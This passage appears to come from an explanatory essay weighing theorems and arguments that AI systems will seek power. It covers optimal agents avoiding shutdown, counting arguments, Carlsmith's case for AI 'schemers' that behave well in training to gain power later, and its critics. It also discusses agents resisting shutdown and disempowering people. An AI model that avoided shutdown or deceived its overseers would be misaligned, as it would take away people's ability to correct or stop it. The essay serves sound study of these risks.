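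The result about shutdown is a special case of a more general one. For most reward functions, a patient agent will not settle in *any* particular state if it has others to settle in. A cleaning robot, for instance, will usually not end up parked in the exact center of the living room. The robot can pass through the center of the room on its way somewhere else, but it can't pass through shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

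In an appendix, Turner and colleagues show that an optimal agent may also tend to avoid power. The agent in their example can go north, to a state from which it can settle in any of three places, or northeast, to a state from which it can settle in only two of them. The north state has a power of 3/4 and the northeast state has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those for which the best place is the one the agent can't reach from the northeast state, because it reaches the other two sooner by going northeast.

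The tendency to seek power holds when each of two choices rules out the outcomes the other could lead to. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, as with shutdown. Gathering resources, however, often delays other outcomes without ruling them out. A robot that takes over the power grid before fetching the coffee can still fetch the coffee later.

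### Agents that do not optimize

Real systems rarely find an optimal policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability. A decision-maker has settings, such as a reward function, that determine what it chooses. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of its settings always turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If every setting that favors the first set has *n* such rearrangements, with no duplicates among them, then at least *n* times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first. This result also settles a question the earlier paper left open, by showing that a larger set of options produces a proportionally stronger tendency to seek power.

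The main illustration is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table shows how many of the six make survival more likely than death under different rules for choosing an ending.

| How the player chooses an ending | Survival more probable | Death more probable | Equal |
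|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with higher rewards much more likely | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last rule is the only one that is not retargetable, because changing the rewards does not affect it. The theorem also covers agents that sample a few options and take the best, and agents that choose at random from a top fraction of their options.

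The fourth rule describes an agent that is content with anything good enough, like Tenenbaum's rational agent. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that this rule, like the others, favors survival in two-thirds of cases, but their figures show two clear cases and four ties, in which the player is as likely to choose the ghost as a fruit. This agent never favors death, but it often has no preference for survival either.

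The theorem is harder to interpret because it applies so broadly. Two of the three endings involve surviving, so a player who picks an ending at random survives two times out of three, without using survival as a means to anything. Even a player who wants the worst outcome by its own standards usually survives. The theorem therefore predicts where many decision-makers will end up, but it doesn't establish Bostrom's explanation, which was that they value power as a means.

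What the rewards attach to also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every first move except down is fatal. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, the best move is one of the four fatal ones in 80% of arrangements, and the agent dies. If rewards attach to where the agent ends up later, the agent goes down the ladder to safety in most arrangements. The same theorem supports both results. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents rewarded for the moves themselves as less worrying, and also less useful.

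Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items can't make it leave. A better algorithm could collect either a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. If it stays for the key, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. They think a newer algorithm, Go-Explore, is probably retargetable in this way.

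From this they speculate that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Their reasoning about capability is plausible, because people want systems they can direct to many different tasks. But being able to redirect a system toward outcomes that require power doesn't make those outcomes common among the tasks people give it. They also name situations in which their results don't apply or are no cause for concern, such as when the AI's decisions aren't retargetable or the AI is aligned with human interests. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) later studied trained agents.

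### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks a similar question using ordinary decision theory in a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, later renamed *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out, and Gallow draws those numbers at random. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that a trained system's desires would be random, but he sets those doubts aside to see whether the case for catastrophe would succeed even if they were.

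He first proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favor one and infinitely many favor the other. Showing that some desires favor an action therefore doesn't show that Sia is likely to choose it, so he turns to probabilities. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list.

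Gallow's test for a bias is easy to pass. An action counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than some of the alternatives, even if she will probably choose something else. With ten options, for example, an action she would choose 15% of the time could qualify.

The size of the biases depends on the decision. Suppose Sia can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain, or take a gamble among all four. The gamble's value is an average of the four outcomes' values, so it can't exceed the value of the best one, and she will almost never take it. But if she must choose between one certain outcome and an even gamble between two others, and her desires come from a uniform distribution, she prefers each option half the time, so there is no bias.

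The bias toward having more choices later varies in the same way. If one action leads to a choice of three outcomes and another to only one, Sia takes the first action 75% of the time, as in the example of the door. If the numbers are 11 and 10, and the two sets don't overlap, the figure is 11/21, or about 52%. The bias depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so an agent that already has many options may show only a slight preference for a few more.

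Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe. A bias toward having more choices later can coincide with seeking power over people, but it doesn't have to. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also rejects the reply that costs would matter less to a superintelligence. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia's costs are low means assuming something about her desires.

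Gallow shows that if we don't know what an agent desires, we can conclude much less about its behavior than Bostrom's list of instrumental goals suggests. His result is not reassuring about an agent that faces an unusually lopsided choice, such as one between shutdown and a vast range of later options. He agrees that the results depend on which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face, and says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

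### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts much of this criticism but tries to preserve what is right about instrumental convergence. He models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. The agent's strategy determines the probability of each outcome. On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of these probability distributions.

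Tarsney also draws the agent's goals at random. He assumes only that the draw treats all outcomes alike, leaves every pattern of preferences possible, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the added options would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

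This last result comes close to the claim that agents *must* seek power, but it holds only when the more powerful position leaves open everything the agent could otherwise do. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet this condition. He thinks survival may come close, since an agent that survives could do nothing and leave the world roughly as it would have been without it. But this idealization leaves out anything the agent has to do or risk to survive.

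Most choices involve tradeoffs, and Tarsney proves that when they do, no general method of ranking an agent's options by power also predicts what a random agent will do. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

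An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the position that lets it rule that outcome out. That position guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the other gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes prefers the other position, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

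This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If its present position is worth 0.4, it should accept up to a 60% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power, but only up to a 0.1% risk if its present position is worth 0.999.

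The coffee robot is in the second situation, since it can almost certainly get the coffee without taking over anything. An agent with an ambitious goal and little chance of achieving it by ordinary means is in the first. Tarsney therefore thinks we could learn a lot from instrumental convergence about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but relatively little about agents with so many rivals that even the most powerful can't get close to it. He doesn't argue that real systems will have random goals, or that aligning them will be hard.

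### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. Turner and colleagues' main result is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but that argument needs catastrophic goal pursuit, which means seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says shutdown avoidance becomes relevant later in the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't just turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent would want to disempower anyone.

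Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent might value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. He also points out that power in the model is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

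Shutdown avoidance is dangerous in itself. If a system has a minor fault and its operators can't turn it off, they have lost their simplest way of correcting it. This is a good reason to care about the theorems, though a robot can disable its off switch without gaining control over anyone.

Another reply is that power is often rivalrous. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can be sure of its outcome only if the others can't prevent it, so an agent that seeks power has to disempower others to some extent. Power isn't always rivalrous, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when agents that seek power would disempower others, and how much.

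Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also discusses a theorem about resources from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015). In their model, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize the regions' total value. Roughly, the agent is willing to drain any region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain a region if it can gain more by using the resources elsewhere. Draining regions is much closer to the feared outcome than avoiding shutdown is. But whether the agent drains the region where people live depends on how much it values what happens there, and Thorstad argues that the theorem is really about tradeoffs among an agent's values.

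Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove. The replies give reasons to think that avoiding shutdown could lead to conflict with people, but none shows that most agents would go as far as permanently disempowering people.

### Dreamland

In his other objection, Thorstad accepts the counting argument but uses it to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and nothing happens there except some internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem then implies that entering it is the better choice under most goals.

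Suppose the button in the door example leads to a Dreamland of nine states instead of to shutdown, and the three rooms stay the same. A patient robot could now settle in any of 12 places, nine of them in Dreamland. With independent random rewards, it presses the button 75% of the time, whereas it went through the door 75% of the time when the button led to shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could deal with the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but he argues that it gives up the method of counting states, because if nine states can count as one, the number of states on each side no longer determines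 what the agent is likely to do.

The best response to the first option is that a real Dreamland would run on computers, which need electricity and which people can switch off. An agent that cared about what happened in Dreamland for years to come would have a reason to keep those computers running, and so to resist shutdown. Thorstad's model excludes this by assuming that nothing outside Dreamland can interfere. But his assumption is no more artificial than those in the original model, and an agent that cared only about the next few minutes of dreaming would have little reason to protect the computers.

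Defenders have a better answer to the second option. An agent might treat nine dream states as one but still distinguish between three rooms, because people build useful agents to affect the world outside. A delivery robot has to tell the right office from the wrong one, but it doesn't need to tell one dream state from another. If its goal treats all nine dream states alike, it distinguishes only four endings, the three rooms and the dream. With independent random rewards for those four, the door is again best 75% of the time.

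This answer preserves the conclusion, but it relies on a claim about what people train agents to care about. If training determines which differences an agent notices, it can also affect which outcomes the agent prefers. The delivery robot's designers will presumably reward it for reaching the right office, and may also reward it for shutting down when told to, so we can no longer assume that every way of assigning rewards to those four endings is equally likely.

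## When "most possible goals" means "probably this system"

In the example of the shutdown button and the three rooms, 18 of the 24 possible goals favor avoiding shutdown. This gives the robot a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown only if all 24 goals are equally likely. Suppose its developers reward it for shutting down when told to, and this makes each of the six goals that favor shutdown 30 times as likely as each of the others. The count is still 18 to 6, but the chance of avoiding shutdown falls to 18/(18 + 180), or about 9%, because it depends on the measure over goals (how likely each goal is), which the count does not supply.

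We can't treat infinitely many possible goals as equally likely. A robot might want to own exactly one paperclip, or two, or any other whole number. If each of these goals had the same probability, the probabilities would add up to infinity, or to zero if each were zero. But they have to add up to 1, so some goals must be more likely than others.

In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) acknowledges that he uses "count" as a loose stand-in for a measure, and says we could count something finite if we needed to. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A real computer can store only finitely many combinations of weights, so we could count those. But we can't work out how likely each combination is just by counting them.

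### Dividing up the possibilities

If we give every possibility equal weight, the result depends on how we divide the possibilities, so equal weights are less neutral than they sound. For the same robot, listing the endings as shutdown and three rooms gives a 75% chance that it stays on. Listing them as "off" and "on" gives 50%, and counting the two halves of each room separately gives 6/7, or about 86%.

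*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from probability theory. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If we pick a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick it.

- *Pick the two ends.* Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the chord's first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands between the two far corners, on a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
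- *Pick a distance from the center.* Choose a point anywhere along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out. The probability is 1/2.
- *Pick the midpoint.* Choose a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point must fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

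All three methods spread the chances evenly over something. To choose between them, we need to know how someone will draw the chord. Similarly, to say how likely an AI system is to have a dangerous goal, we need to know something about the process that produces its goals.

A commenter on the post objected that the choice of measure hardly matters, because almost any way of dividing up the possible goals leaves only a tiny share that are friendly to humans, unless we build in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave a comparison from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet intelligent animals commonly have legs because natural selection favored them.

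Training also puts a lot of specific information into a system, so the objection doesn't show that unfriendly goals are likely. But the biological comparison leaves open whether training puts in the right information. According to the post, a count can be some evidence, but we should give it less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems.

### Gas in two chambers

In some cases, counting does give near-certainty. If gas particles move between two equal, connected chambers until they are well mixed, each particle is equally likely to be in either chamber, wherever the others are. The more particles there are, the less likely it is that one chamber holds noticeably more than half.

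| Number of particles | Chance that more than 55% are on the left |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about 0.07% |
| 10,000 | less than 1 in 10²² |

A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so the chance that most of the air in a room will gather at one end is negligible.

This works because we know the measure, the particles move independently, and there are many of them. If any of these conditions fails, the prediction can be wrong. For example, if a slight bias gives each of the 10,000 particles a 56% chance of being on the left instead of 50%, the chance that more than 55% are on the left rises from less than 1 in 10²² to about 98%. If there is no bias but the particles stick together in clumps of 100, only 100 things move independently, so the chance is back to about 14%.

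For the goals of trained systems, a measure exists in principle. Developers could repeat the same training many times from different random starting weights and record how often each goal resulted. But nobody can calculate these frequencies for an advanced system, and repeating a large training run thousands of times would cost far too much. Rough guesses are risky because, as the gas example shows, a modest error in the measure can reverse the prediction.

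Independence is also doubtful. The same data and rewards shape all of a system's tendencies, so if training encourages one bad tendency, it may well encourage others. The large number of possible goals doesn't make the result predictable either. The gas is predictable because we average over many particles, whereas training a single system is more like drawing one goal from many, and some goals may be more likely to be drawn than others.

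### Counting plans instead of goals

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI, made an argument that appears to avoid assumptions about an AI system's goals. He imagines drawing a plan at random from every plan anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He thinks the danger comes from the task, even if the system carrying it out has no ill will toward humans.

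Bensinger's claim is about most *plans* that achieve one difficult goal, whereas Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about what a wide range of *goals* have in common. The two are related, because such plans presumably need a lot of energy and equipment, and protection from interference. But Bensinger's claim could be true even if few AI systems ever had ambitious goals of their own, because people might ask them to do ambitious things.

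Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, replies that Bensinger has made an assumption about the AI after all. Whether a successful plan would *probably* be dangerous depends on how likely the system is to choose each successful plan, and weighting plans by length is an assumption about those probabilities. A system that is averse to lying will choose differently from one that hates people, even if both can choose from the same plans.

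Suppose 1,000 plans could succeed and 990 of them are dangerous. A system that picks one at random picks a dangerous plan 99% of the time. A system that rejects dangerous plans before choosing never picks one. A system that picks the plan most likely to work may pick either kind, because its choice depends on whether that one plan is dangerous, not on how many of the others are.

Turner accepts that the world limits what a careful system can achieve. If the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of working and the best safe one has 70%, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Researchers call this loss an "alignment tax". Its size depends on the task, but whether the system accepts it depends on how the system makes decisions. If no safe plan could work, the danger would come from attempting the task itself.

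A commenter defended Bensinger with a comparison to gas. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. The best simple explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and time the door's movements to trap more, but that possibility doesn't make the simple explanation a bad one. The commenter thought Turner had shown only that an AI system *could* favor safe plans, not that real ones would.

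This is a fair criticism of Turner's reply, which doesn't establish how likely dangerous plans are. But people who close doors normally ignore the particles, whereas developers try to influence which plans their systems choose. They are more like someone operating the tracking device, though an imperfect one, since they can reward or penalize only what they can detect. If a dangerous plan looks safe to them, training may fail to discourage it. Bensinger's argument is therefore stronger for tasks in which people can't tell safe plans from dangerous ones.

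### Thorstad on rearranged values

Thorstad raises a similar objection to the theorems about rearranging rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has. He suggests that the rearrangements are relevant only if we can say that an agent that wants shutdown is *lucky* to want it, since it could easily have had one of the other arrangements.

He thinks this is often false. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he would rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, and valued those at −150 and −500, there would be 24 ways to arrange the four values, and a crime would have the highest value in 18 of them. Yet having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

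Thorstad is right about the count, but he also claims that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing, because an agent might understand what people value without caring about it. To support a similar point, Thorstad reports telling GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its response ruled out infecting everyone with tumors to speed up its research. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

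Thorstad's confidence that he would not easily have become a robber also draws on a lifetime of seeing how people behave, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent systems.

### Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith applies counting to a more specific danger, which he calls a schemer. This is an AI system that understands its training and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It behaves well while developers test it, for much the same reason that a dishonest job candidate behaves well at an interview.

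Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as gold coins, something that closely tracks gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More goals are therefore compatible with doing well as a schemer than as a non-schemer. On this argument, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

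Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not rely on it. It depends on the training procedure being equally likely to produce any system that gets a high reward, but the procedure may favor some *kinds* of system over others. In a later reply to critics, he compares this to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If he is equally likely to choose any cuisine, the chance is 33%. If he loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may hardly matter.

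Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a huge imbalance. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to improve performance. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough. A large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but the example shows why a large number of bad possibilities needn't make a bad outcome likely.

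For this to help, the steps must favor non-schemers. If a schemer and an honest system give the same answers, rewards based on those answers can't favor either one. Carlsmith hopes the two won't perform quite the same. A schemer has to work out how good behavior serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to act on that goal, and this extra reasoning might reduce its performance enough for training to favor a system that doesn't scheme.

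Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more persuasive. Many different goals could lead a system to scheme, so without a good reason to think that training will avoid them, he gives scheming substantial weight. He calls this the "hazy counting argument" and admits that it is unprincipled. Taking other arguments into account, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a system that has coherent goals, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and comes from standard training methods. This is a personal estimate that he didn't derive from a count.

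### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network *overfits* when it memorizes its training examples but does badly on new ones. There are vastly more ways to do badly on new examples than to do well, so by the reasoning of the counting argument, training should almost always produce networks that overfit.

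They illustrate this with a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the network trains on 992 of them. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get nearly every problem wrong. Yet trained networks learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad solutions, citing experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, even though bad solutions were nearby. Training therefore strongly favors some solutions over others.

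Belrose and Pope also attack the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favor one. Coins and dice give the rule little support, because people make them to be fair. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a network learns many patterns of behavior, which people may find it useful to describe as a goal. If they are right, we can't treat training as a random draw from a list of goals.

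They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, endorses their criticism and says the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence for scheming.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete sets of answers to every possible question, when they should have counted weight settings. Many weight settings can produce the same function. Suppose ten functions fit the training data and only one of them gives good answers to new questions. If that function accounts for 991 of the 1,000 weight settings that fit the data, a function picked at random is good 10% of the time, while a setting picked at random is good 99.1% of the time. Simple functions tend to have more settings, so counting settings can explain why networks don't usually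 overfit.

Hubinger's reply supports counting as a method, but it doesn't establish that schemers are more numerous. As a critic of the reply pointed out, whether more weight settings produce schemers than honest systems is an empirical question, and nobody has shown that they do. Hubinger thinks researchers don't understand real networks well enough to do this count effectively.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes defends counting in another way, by arguing that it is equivalent to favoring simple descriptions. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer description than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. The shorter description allows a huge number of goals, almost all bad. He also argues that the comparison with overfitting fails for a capable schemer, because every long-term goal is compatible with good performance in training.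 But he agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think a system can't scheme.

Carlsmith replies that we can be wrong about one thing without being wrong about another. Suppose the town also has 1,000 movie theaters and 100 golf courses, and we learn that Bob played golf. It was reasonable to guess that he had gone to a movie, and we can't infer much about where he eats from his liking for golf. Similarly, unless the same tendency in training prevents both overfitting and scheming, learning that networks don't overfit doesn't help us predict whether they will scheme. Carlsmith says that Belrose and Pope haven't identified such a tendency. If networks don't overfit because training favors simplicity, some schemers' goals may be simple too.

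Belrose and Pope's parody refutes the strict argument by showing that we can't move directly from "there are more of them" to "training will probably produce one". But it doesn't support their figure of 0.1%, because refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. For that, they need their separate claims about what training favors. One is that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing a subtle cue. They give these claims only briefly and promise to defend them elsewhere.

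### Goals that fit the training

Since training rules out many goals, we could count only those that remain. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) do this with a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They assume that the agent's actual goal is drawn at random from this set, with every goal equally likely.

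They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár next put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. In training, it never encountered the shutdown state or any state it can reach from here, so swapping the rewards of these states doesn't change whether a goal fits the training. Suppose the agent can keep returning to *n* of these states and cares enough about later rewards. Then, among the goals that fit the training, at least *n* favor carrying on for every one that favors shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár give the share that avoid shutdown as *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as for the door with *n* rooms behind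 it.

The result is so strong partly because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly. For example, if the agent can choose between shutdown and staying in one of three rooms, and γ, which sets how much later rewards matter, is 0.9, then staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. If all four rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only 1 goal in 4,000, so the formula's 75% for three rooms is far too low.

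This also depends on their assumption that no reward is negative. If the four rewards are evenly spread between −1 and 0, carrying on brings repeated penalties, while shutting down brings only one. Shutdown is then best for about 86% of goals. This assumption matters because designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish quickly.

Krakovna and Kramár list their assumptions and hope that later work will relax them. Besides nonnegative rewards and enough concern for the future, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new one. If developers let the agent practice shutting down during training, the theorem would no longer apply, because the rewards for shutdown could no longer vary freely.

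The uniform draw is the hardest assumption to defend. It supplies the missing measure by assuming that what the agent learned in training doesn't affect how it values new states. Belrose and Pope's addition example shows the flaw. If a network's answers to new problems were drawn uniformly from all those compatible with training, it would almost never add correctly. Even the CoinRun agent, which made a mistake, didn't behave at random but kept its preference for reaching the end of the level in the new situation. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the agent's mistake.

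Krakovna and Kramár show that good behavior in training does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown later. But their percentages apply to real systems only if those systems carry over as little from training as the uniform draw assumes. Evidence about how training shapes goals is therefore also evidence about which measure to use.

### From one system to thousands

If 5,000 systems each independently have a 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). As with the gas, this near-certainty comes from the combination of a known probability, independence and large numbers.

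Copies of one model have the same weights, so if training gave one of them a dangerous goal, it gave that goal to all of them. If the 0.1% is the chance that training produced such a model, and the copies behave alike, the chance that at least one of 5,000 copies seeks power is still 0.1%. With five independently trained models and 1,000 copies of each, it is about 0.5%. Even separately trained models may not be fully independent, since companies use similar methods and much of the same data.

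Copies can still face different situations. Suppose we know that a model seeks power in 0.1% of the situations it faces, and that each of 5,000 copies independently faces one. The chance that at least one copy seeks power is then 99.3% again, because the situations are now drawn independently. In practice, we may not know how often the model seeks power. If there is a 50% chance that it never does and a 50% chance that it does in 0.2% of situations, the average is still 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of the 5,000 copies seeks power is just under 50%, and adding more copies can't raise it above 50%.

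We can't simply multiply Belrose and Pope's 0.1% by the number of systems in use. It is their degree of belief that scheming will arise on its own in future AI systems, and if they are wrong about that, they could be wrong about thousands of systems at once.

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one system seeks power, but it also means that many may do so together. If each of 5,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of seeking power, the average number that do is five, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, usually a handful will seek power, and people may be able to contain them with the help of the other systems. If they are identical copies in similar situations, almost certainly none will, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 5,000 will.

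## What variation and selection guarantee in biology

A third argument that AI systems must seek power is based on evolution, rather than on means-end reasoning from an agent's goal or on counting the goals it might have. On this argument, wherever things vary, leave copies and compete, some kinds will take over, whatever anyone intended. Biologists and philosophers have spent decades working out what variation and selection guarantee among living things. Selection here means change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies than others.

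### Lewontin's conditions

Charles Darwin gave the example of wolves whose long legs help them catch prey. Faster wolves are less likely to starve, so they leave more pups, and the pups inherit their long legs. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced this reasoning to three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes his 1978 version, which comes to this:

- *Variation.* Individuals within a species differ in their bodies and behavior.
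- *Heredity.* On average, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
- *Differential fitness.* Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

In an earlier version, from 1970, Lewontin required offspring to inherit fitness itself, and not just the trait.

The conditions in lists like this are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that biologists and philosophers often present them as both.

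Some populations meet all three conditions and don't change. Suppose a moth's size depends on a gene with two versions, and each moth carries two copies. Large moths have two copies of the first version, small moths have two of the second, and medium moths have one of each. Suppose large and small moths leave 80% as many offspring as medium ones. If each version makes up half of all the copies, the lower fertility of large and small moths reduces both versions equally, so each still makes up half in the next generation. Size varies, moths inherit it, and it affects how many offspring they leave, yet the population doesn't change. Darwin used his theory to explain this kind of stability in plant species that keep two or three forms of flower.

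A trait can decline even when all three conditions appear to favor it. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, a population might have two tall plants and two short ones. One tall plant has three short offspring, and the other has one tall offspring. Each short plant has one short offspring. Tall plants have twice as many offspring as short ones on average, and only tall plants have tall offspring, but the share of tall plants still falls from a half to one in six.

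Populations can also evolve without meeting the conditions. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, two variants leave the same number of offspring per parent, but one reproduces twice as fast and takes over.

Lewontin's conditions describe how selection usually works, but they don't guarantee that a population will change or determine the direction of any change. A guarantee would have to account for how offspring differ from their parents.

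### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that does this. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains how it works. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

- *zᵢ* is the value of the trait in parent *i*, such as its height. For a trait that an individual either has or lacks, *zᵢ* is 1 or 0.
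- *wᵢ* is the parent's fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves, and *w̄* is the average fitness of all the parents.
- Δ*z̄* is the change in the average value of the trait between parents and offspring.
- Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. This is the selection term.
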